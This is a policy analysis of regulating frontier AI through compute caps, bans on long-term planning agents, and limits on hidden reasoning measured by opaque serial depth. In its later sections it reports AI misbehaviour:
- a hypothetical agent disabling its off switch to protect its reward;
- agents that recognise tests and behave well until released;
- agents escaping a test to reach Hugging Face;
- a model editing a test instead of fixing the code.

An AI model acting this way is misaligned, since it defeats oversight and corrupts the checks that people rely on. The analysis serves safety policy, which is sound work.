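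Aguirre concedes that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt civilization. No company could pay for harm on that scale, so liability would fail for some systems that the cap allows. Regulating those systems would depend on licensing, the slowest part of the plan to set up. To avoid this gap, lawmakers would have to put the cap at the point where the worst plausible harm exceeds what a developer can pay, even if superintelligence would take far more compute. By that standard, the cap should be below 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP if GPT-6 Astra could do more damage than OpenAI could pay for, and below 10^26 if the smaller Claude models could do more damage than Anthropic could pay for.

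## How better algorithms and inference weaken a compute limit

Whatever the cap, developers will be able to train a more capable model each year with the same number of FLOP, because they keep finding better methods and data. They can also use computation in ways that a cap on training may not count, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers.

### How fast training is becoming more efficient

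The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, showing how well the models predicted two standard collections of text. The paper fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, training data and year of publication. It used the effect of the year, with size and data held fixed, to measure improvements in methods. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, with a wide margin of error from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

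Some newer estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who took the falling price of using open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year* reports some higher central estimates, with three- to eightfold from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues and about tenfold from Scher.

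MIRI's 16- to 60-fold estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability others have already achieved. For each score on an index of general ability, the estimate's author drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that score. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and another matched it a year later with 5 × 10^23, the rate would be 20-fold per year. The overall figure depends on how much weight each score gets, and the author chose those weights by judgment. Catching up is easier than going first, since followers can copy published methods and train on the output of better models.

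The slower rates are more relevant to a cap meant to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models. But if a dangerous model already exists and the cap is meant to stop others from reproducing it, the catch-up rate matters more.

Compute needs can fall sharply in a single step. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and needed about a tenth of its compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes the saving to three techniques: a more compact way of storing earlier text, a better mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. Llama's design was deliberately conventional, so the comparison exaggerates the general trend in efficiency.

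### What 10^24 FLOP could do in five years

If methods improve by a factor g each year, a cap of C will after t years allow what C × g^t would have allowed at the start. To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall to C / g^t. The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP:

| Improvement per year | After five years, 10^24 FLOP does what this much did at the start | Cap that would hold capability constant | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 |
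|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 | 6.2 years |
| 10× | 10^29 | 10^19 | 3 years |
| 60× | 8 × 10^32 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.7 years |

At threefold a year, the cap would have to fall to what 16 H100s can do in about a week at 40 percent of their rated speed. At tenfold, it would have to fall to what one H100 can do at that speed in seven hours. The bottom row's cap of 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP is absurd, since a single H100 at full speed does that much in little more than a second, and it shows why extrapolating a catch-up rate for five years is unsound.

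Even the threefold rate might not last under a cap, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed to training efficiency. Together with published results on other innovations, these experiments accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale.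 A cap that kept training runs small would therefore also slow some of the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow runs much larger than those experiments, so it may leave much of the benefit available.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published rare data on how its models have improved before any post-training. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability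 of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before then and has risen by about 17 percent a year since.

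The chart has dates along the bottom, so this does not mean that training efficiency improved seven times faster. Raschka would like to see training FLOP on that axis instead. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Under the scaling law in the first section, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, so a sudden burst of spending on compute could produce a sharp drop without any new ideas.

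A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and at the same time applied two years of accumulated research with a lot of unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but it fits the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during that time, which could have hidden some early progress if the chart does not correct for it. The test sample is also small.

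Separate evidence suggests that Anthropic's methods are improving faster than before. A METR investigation, discussed in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), found that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra infers that efficiency must be growing two to three times as fast as before, since it is only one of the inputs to progress. If efficiency previously grew threefold a year, it would now be growing 9- to 27-fold a year.

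This inference is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. The speedup would then come from reinforcement learning, whose gains a compute limit can miss in a different way.

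### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Under a limit based only on pretraining, they would have counted as nearly the same model.

Reinforcement learning no longer uses only a small amount of compute. A forum comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, a law that counted only pretraining would miss nearly half of that model's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European rules and California's SB 53 avoid this by counting later training too. But they need to specify whether the compute spent on a model's failed attempts at training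 problems counts, because generating an attempt is inference, and a developer may generate many attempts for each one the model learns from.

Reinforcement learning has improved some AI capabilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that gave models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

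A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation for inference. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-1 test of visual puzzles, an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024 with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The second score took about 172 times as much computation but no additional training. Using that much more computation to halve the number of mistakes is not worthwhile for most customers, but it could be for somebody who needs a single answer, such as the design of a weapon.

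*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. At that rate, a result that now costs 172 times as much as an ordinary one will fall to the ordinary one's current price in about two years. This rate does not belong in the erosion table because it measures price, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips.

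Limits on FLOP/s restrict inference directly, but they also weaken over time. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of FLOP/s could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Copying a larger model

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually larger, model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. After DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning, it scored 47 percent on a difficult American mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on 800,000 samples prepared with its much larger R1 model, the score was 72.6 percent.

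That training took very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the usual formula gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow 65 times as much for further training of an existing model. Under the European guidelines, a company that did this would be far below the one-third threshold and would not take on a provider's duties for the whole model.

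Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, because a small model learns only from its teacher's answers. It therefore weakens a cap more if the cap takes effect after somebody has built a dangerous model. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, any of which could serve as a teacher.

### Training at many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites makes its FLOP total harder to see, though it does not change the total. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), from the company Prime Intellect, describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 machines on three continents worked on it at once. They exchanged results only occasionally and in compressed form, which cut data traffic about 400-fold. Even with machines on different continents, the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing.

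Each machine held eight H100s, half of what the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. At the same efficiency, 50 such machines could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, though someone would have to buy 400 chips and keep 50 sites secret. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take the same machines 24 years, so the method is a serious threat to a low cap but only a minor one to a high cap.

### Does faster matrix multiplication change the count?

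Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n^3 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method that takes about n^2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the company released a proof in November that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean.

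Llama 3.1 405B uses grids about 16,000 numbers wide. At that size, n^2.25 is about 1,400 times smaller than n^3. Developers almost certainly can't get the full reduction, though any FLOP cap would be meaningless if they could. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large grids and leaves out a constant multiplier. For earlier record-breaking methods, that multiplier was so large that no real computer could benefit from them. AI chips also have circuits built for the ordinary method.

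Strassen's 1969 method is a more realistic comparison. It replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, so using it once saves at most 12.5 percent. That equals about six weeks of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year. In practice, extra additions and data movement reduce the saving.

The law could still become ambiguous about how to count operations. The formula based on parameters and tokens assumes the ordinary method, so it would give a higher count than the number of operations actually performed by a developer using a faster one. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by defining the cap in terms of the ordinary method, even for developers who use a faster one.

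### What the largest clusters still provide

Compute still matters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers were clearly more efficient than others. But among the most capable models, higher training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance, so a developer that wanted the best model usually needed one of the largest training runs.

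A cap would greatly slow progress at the frontier. Until 2024, compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year, the combined growth was 12- to 15-fold. A cap would leave only the improvement in methods, cutting growth by more than half on a logarithmic scale. Growth might slow further, because researchers also need large clusters to test new methods.

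The study ends in 2025 and fits more recent models less well. According to Anthropic, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. China's progress also suggests that better methods can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. At a catch-up rate of tenfold a year, that sevenfold gap would take ten months to close, which is roughly how far behind the best Chinese models are. This check is rough because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and a country's total computing power is not the same as the size of its largest training run.

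### Repairing the cap

The most obvious fix is to lower the cap every year, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal would let officials do. A trigger threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models, by contrast, has to rise as those models improve. A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would give developers and inspectors some certainty, but someone has to choose the rate. If the schedule assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year and actual progress is tenfold, the cap will be about 400 times too loose after five years. The opposite error would make it about 400 times too strict and ban a great deal of harmless work. Either way, inspectors will have to look for ever smaller clusters, and if the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, it will soon be so low that they cannot find all the clusters capable of exceeding it.

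Counting all the compute behind a model's output would cover reinforcement learning, distillation and heavy inference. Aguirre's accounting rule does some of this, since it includes larger models that supplied training data. But the necessary records may be impossible to keep. A developer that trains on text from the internet does not know which parts a model wrote, or how much compute that model took. To count inference, the authorities would also need to know which answers belong to the same project, so they would have to look closely at what customers are doing.

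A limit on the number of chips a developer may own or rent avoids most arguments about how to count compute. It restricts both training and inference, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can reconstruct a training run. But it would also restrict a hospital or weather service that needs many chips. It does not address better methods, and it would have to account for better chips.

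Of these fixes, only restricting research targets algorithmic progress itself. Scher and colleagues include it for that reason, even though it means policing what scientists study and publish.

Pachocki proposes basing common limits on perplexity and other measures instead of on compute alone. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods could not weaken such a limit, because it would apply to the result of pretraining, however little compute that took.

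But perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning at all, and each company measures it in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could do without the letter Z, so a developer could presumably make a model bad at predicting one letter, which would worsen its perplexity but barely affect its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a limit on perplexity, though they think other ways of slowing AI would be better.

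In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper. According to Lorica, Anthropic's concerns include that companies would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A temporary compute cap has the same weakness. Researchers could keep improving their methods in small experiments, and when the cap ended, developers would apply several years of improvements to much larger training runs all at once. If gw is right, something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026 after only two years, without any cap.

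## Banning a kind of model: long-term planning agents and hidden reasoning

A legislature could ban a kind of model regardless of how much compute is used to train it. Better algorithms would not weaken such a ban the way they weaken a compute cap, because a banned design stays banned even when it takes less compute to train. The hard part is writing a definition clear enough for an inspector to apply and narrow enough to spare useful products. Researchers have suggested banning agents that plan over long periods and models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text.

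### Agents that plan far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better advance a given goal over a long period.

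Their main example is an agent that reinforcement learning has trained to collect as much reward as possible. People can withhold the reward, for instance by switching the agent off, so the agent has a reason to stop them. Suppose it earns one unit of reward a day for ten years and expects a 10 percent chance that people will switch it off halfway. A shutdown would lose it 1,825 units, so its expected loss is about 180 units. If it could disable the off switch with five days' work, it would give up only five units to avoid that loss. An agent that cared only about a ten-day task, with the same chance of a shutdown halfway, would expect to lose half a unit and would leave the switch alone.

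Michael Cohen, the lead author, said in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that some long-term planning agents might be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those. He has also designed a safer alternative, an agent in a sealed room whose only goal is the reward it gets before the door opens. He admits that confining the agent this way would be inconvenient for many businesses.

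Ordinary product regulation would let a developer build the agent and test it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research center where Cohen worked, explains why this may fail. To learn whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers have to give it the chance, and a capable agent might take it. They could stage a fake chance, but an agent that recognized the fake would have every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen adds that years of good results from agents that could not recognize a fake would be no evidence of how the first agent able to do so would behave.

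In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test, which shows that testing can be dangerous. But people stopped the agents and learned a lot from the episode, so testing still works on agents at that level, though with accidents. The argument in *Science* is about more capable agents, and nobody knows how capable agents would have to be before tests stopped being informative.

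### Controls on what it takes to build one

Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Their article's abstract mentions mandatory reporting and controls on production. In the interview, Cohen said a government could list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, estimate the resources and the kind of training that would produce them, and ban long-term planning agents above that level. For other countries, he suggested treaties or restrictions on their access to the necessary hardware.

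Compute would be one of the proxies, though Cohen called it crude. He was unsure whether the safe level was 10 to the "20 something" FLOP or 10 to the "30 something". Even 10^30, the bottom of the second range, is about a thousand times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. A limit there would forbid nothing for years, while a limit at 10^25 would cover many existing models if they counted as planning agents.

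The proposal would exempt systems that purely imitate people, whatever their size. Cohen expects a perfect imitator to act only as competently as the people it copies, even if copying them takes superhuman computation. The proposal is therefore much narrower than MIRI's compute cap, since a developer could still train an enormous model to predict text. But Cohen thinks someone might retrain such a model toward another goal and bring out abilities it had not shown while imitating people. The exemption would therefore need a rule about later training.

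### Do the agents of 2026 count?

In 2024, Cohen called chatbots a kind of "unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and most of their strength came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. Raschka describes how developers now teach a model to use a computer. They give it a task, show it screenshots, and let it choose clicks and key presses until it succeeds or fails. Training then strengthens the choices that led to success.

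A model trained this way learns to choose actions to achieve a later result, which nearly meets the definition. But the definition does not say how long a "long" period is. A legislature could choose an hour, which would cover many coding agents, or a year, which would cover hardly any.

A developer could also say that it designed its model to predict the next token, and that the customer supplied the goal. Another company might write a program that runs for a month, repeatedly giving the model the same goal and a record of its progress. Together the two companies would have built something very like a long-term planning agent, though neither would have built it alone.

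An inspector also cannot recognize long-term planning agents from their architecture. Two models could have the same layers and number of parameters, and only one might be a planning agent, because their developers rewarded different things during training. The inspector would have to read the training code, as MIRI's list of approved methods would also require.

*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) applies the idea to agents built from language models. Osogami points out that compute measures can miss agents that gain ability during inference, and proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes the proposed ban seriously but only advises developers to be very cautious.

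The ban has become harder to pass since 2024, when it would mostly have forbidden systems that nobody had built. Read broadly, it would now cover one of the main products of every leading developer, unless the words "sufficiently capable" excluded them. The ban's scope would depend mostly on those words, and the capability they describe is hard to measure. The reasoning about long-term rewards is still a good argument for caution in training, but a court could not apply the definition as written.

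### Reasoning in text and reasoning in numbers

Hidden reasoning, the other proposed target, is easier to define. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through its layers in sequence to produce a token. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the first layer. Each pass allows only a limited amount of reasoning, so on hard problems the model writes out intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and reads them back as it continues.

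People can read the notes as well. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes an experiment in which a model had to make some software pass a test. The model wrote that it would "fudge" the test, then changed the test instead of fixing the software. A supervisor who read the note could have stepped in before the model changed the test. Chains of thought also helped investigators work out what had happened at Hugging Face.

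The reasoning notes a model writes do not record everything that happens inside it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from several competing developers, calls the notes a useful but imperfect safeguard. It also calls the safeguard fragile, because a change in how developers build models could destroy it.

Developers have a reason to make that change, because text can carry much less information than a model's hidden states. In one example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits. The hidden state behind it is a list of 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. A model that passed its hidden states forward, instead of converting each one to a token, might reason faster and with less computation. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese", and people can't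 read it directly.

### Opaque serial depth

A law against hidden reasoning needs a way to measure how much reasoning is hidden, because even an ordinary model does some of its reasoning between one token and the next. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. Only steps that have to wait for earlier steps count, so a thousand multiplications done at the same time add just one step to the chain.

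Counting in layers shows how much the design matters:

| Design | Longest run of layers without readable text |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, with a written token after each pass | 100 |
| A 50-layer block that runs eight times before each token | 400 |
| 100 layers, with the final hidden state fed back in place of a token, 1,000 times | 100,000 |
| A memory of hidden states that lasts from one conversation to the next | No limit |

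In the ordinary model in the top row, a layer can use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers computed there. Any path through the hidden numbers therefore moves upward and reaches the top after 100 layers. The looped model in the second row uses the same layers repeatedly. In the third row, the path returns to the bottom after every pass, so its total length has no fixed limit and grows for as long as the model runs.

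The actual measure counts elementary operations on at most two numbers, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, since a chip can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds. By this count, Google's Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 in its 1-billion-parameter version and at most 11,662 in its 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the larger version's depth.

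A model's depth is quite different from its size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, but 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion. A limit on depth would still let developers build very large models.

It would also restrict how the planning agents described in *Science* could plan. Under widely believed mathematical conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems, however much work it does in parallel. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass and would have to write its longer plans down.

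### Turning the measure into a legal limit

The result depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, roughly, a model's outputs count as readable if it first learned to produce them by imitating things people understand, such as text or computer code. Under this standard, the developer may not add new symbols with no human meaning, or alter the model so that ordinary words become a code for its hidden states.

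The authors work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, which gives a rough formula for an ordinary model:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is the number of values in a hidden state, and both logarithms round up. If the 100-layer model in the table has a width of 16,384 and reads up to 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 56 + 17 + 17 = 90 operations, so the model's depth is 9,000. The looped model has a depth of 36,000, and the model that feeds its hidden state back 1,000 times has a depth of 9 million.

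According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. A limit of 50,000 would therefore permit all of today's known models while staying far below the depth that long hidden reasoning needs. Few compute thresholds in this field have such a clear gap on either side.

The limit would be less clear-cut for looped models, which can approach it one loop at a time. With the same 50-layer block, a developer could run 11 loops before passing 50,000. Whether that is too many depends on how much a model can work out in 11 loops, which nobody knows precisely.

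The measure is also imperfect. Redwood Research's definition gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it counts some long chains of trivial calculations, which Redwood considers a flaw. The two groups count operations slightly differently, so a statute would have to specify a method and let officials correct it.

A ban written in words could work less well than a numerical limit. Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, uses a component that carries a running summary from token to token. A law against passing hidden states between tokens might forbid the model outright, even though its depth is within the current range. Redwood Research does find the design somewhat concerning, but a numerical limit would at least regulate the model according to how much hidden reasoning it allows.

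Like a compute cap, a depth limit would become less effective as methods improved, because better training can let a model do more in a single pass without adding layers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, 2026) drew attention to looping in the model's design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the story came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

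OpenAI's Pachocki replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied the looping. Raschka notes that twice as many ordinary layers could equally explain a doubled depth.

The main technical reply to the critics is that a looped model can do no more hidden reasoning than an ordinary model that runs the same number of layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers of computation before each token of text, as an ordinary 44-layer model does. Looping mainly saves memory, because the second pass reuses the parameters of the first. A law against loops would forbid this model but allow an ordinary 100-layer model, which can do more than twice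 as much hidden reasoning.

The reply is right about any particular depth, but a looped model's depth can change after training, whereas an ordinary model's is fixed. Raschka describes an experimental looped model in which two layers come first, a block of four repeats, and two more come last. Whoever runs it can choose 8 loops or 64, which makes the same model 36 or 260 layers deep. An inspector who approved the design would also have to check how many loops the company was using.

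"Within a factor of two" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because depth has grown so slowly that Redwood Research equates a doubling with years of ordinary growth. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's depth secret, so nobody outside the company can turn Pachocki's statement into a number.

According to Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Astra's design, many critics worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

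OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but the cause is disputed. Redwood Research says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important factor. Raschka points to shorter notes, which better models often write because they make fewer mistakes. Pachocki says monitoring is getting harder across the field for reasons that do not depend on architecture. If he is right, a ban on looping would have left much of the problem in place.

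### What a ban would cost

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use the term "monitorability tax" for what a company gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Companies may voluntarily agree to accept a low tax, but if it is high, any company that accepts it will fall behind those that don't, and governments may have to require all of them to keep reasoning readable, perhaps by treaty.

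Estimates of the tax vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. If training efficiency triples each year, giving that up would set a developer back by eight months to two years. Raschka reports a more careful comparison from September 2026, which held computation per token and total parameters roughly equal. In that comparison, looped models saved only 6.8 to 18 percent of training compute, or three weeks to two months of progress.

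The lower estimate is more convincing for a decision about looping, since running a block twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two blocks once. But it comes from models with up to 54 billion parameters, and the benefit might be larger in frontier models. It also doesn't cover models that feed their hidden states back for thousands of steps. If those turned out to be much better, a ban would sacrifice far more performance, and developers would be far more tempted to break it.

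### A rule on design or a rule on results

Instead of forbidding deep hidden reasoning, a law could require developers to show that people can still find out when a model is doing something seriously wrong. Developers could meet this requirement with readable notes, tools that translate a model's hidden states, or a method nobody has invented yet.

A rule on results is attractive because it directly regulates what people care about. It would cover an ordinary model whose notes had become uninformative, which a depth limit would miss. It would also give developers a reason to invest in better tools for looking inside models. A design ban removes some of that incentive, and it might remain in force long after the tools had made it unnecessary.

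But a regulator can apply a design rule before training begins, because the plans are enough to work out a model's depth. A rule on results, like a capability rule, can't be applied until the model is finished. At the 2024 prices quoted earlier, a training run the size of Astra's costs about $660 million. With every new model, a company that has spent that much will argue hard that its evidence is good enough, and will much prefer a small repair to starting again.

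The evidence may also come too late. A new design might make little difference in its first version but a large difference three versions later, after the company has built its software and research around it. And evaluators tend to look for kinds of misbehavior they already know, whereas a model's readable notes sometimes reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for.

These arguments support a design rule for the extreme cases, such as long hidden reasoning and lasting hidden memories. Such designs differ enormously from current models, few companies have invested much in them yet, and a mistake could be hard to reverse. For a model with two or three loops, a rule on results makes more sense, because how readable its reasoning will be is hard to predict from the design alone. A legislature could adopt both rules, with an expiry date on the ban to force a review.

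### Disclosure and inspection

A milder option would let developers choose their designs but make them report what they chose. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the depth of their most capable models at regular intervals and have an outside body confirm it. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as good as the best public ones of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company doesn't plan to sell. Companies would also publish their policy on trading readability for performance.

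Each company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, so that outsiders could interpret the figure. Pachocki made this kind of comparison for Astra, but against a baseline that outsiders could not examine.

An inspector cannot infer a secret design from the chips, because a cluster running a looped model looks much like one running an ordinary model. Redwood Research suggests that auditors interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without seeing the design. Auditors could also use free software published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which needs only the code that describes a model, takes a few seconds, and gives a figure about 28 percent too high. An auditor could watch a company run the software and take away only that figure.

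Neither method would catch a company that showed the auditor the wrong model. To deter this, the penalty for lying would have to exceed what the secret was worth, and the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53 would be far too low.

Disclosure also works only if publicity changes what companies do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) shows how weak an industry norm can be. In January 2026 the forum, whose members include OpenAI, recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written notes for long reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give a similar view inside the model. It added that other considerations might override this preference. The report about Astra came eight months later. OpenAI can plausibly say that it followed the recommendation, since almost any design is compatible with it.

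The forum sensibly declines to recommend that companies publish the notes themselves, because outside pressure might lead them to train their models to write notes that look respectable.

### From proposals to law

None of the European or American laws described so far forbids an architecture. Most of the pressure for such a ban has come from researchers. Delaney and colleagues treat national rules and treaties as possibilities, and recommend that governments prepare by developing ways to verify compliance. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on legal grounds for readable AI, because systems that can't be monitored undermine accountability. This argument adds to Aguirre's doubts about relying on ordinary negligence law.

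IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reported in December that Microsoft also wants a ban on neuralese, in which AI agents exchange numbers instead of words. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents using it could work faster but would be harder for people to monitor and control.

A ban on agents exchanging hidden states would be narrower than a depth limit, since it would still allow a single model to do any amount of hidden reasoning. But it would cover exchanges that a depth limit could miss, because agents can share parts of their hidden states in ways that add little to their measured depth.

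## A ban defined by capability: the Sanders–Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban AI systems based on what they can do, regardless of their design. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI, and people who broke the law could go to prison.

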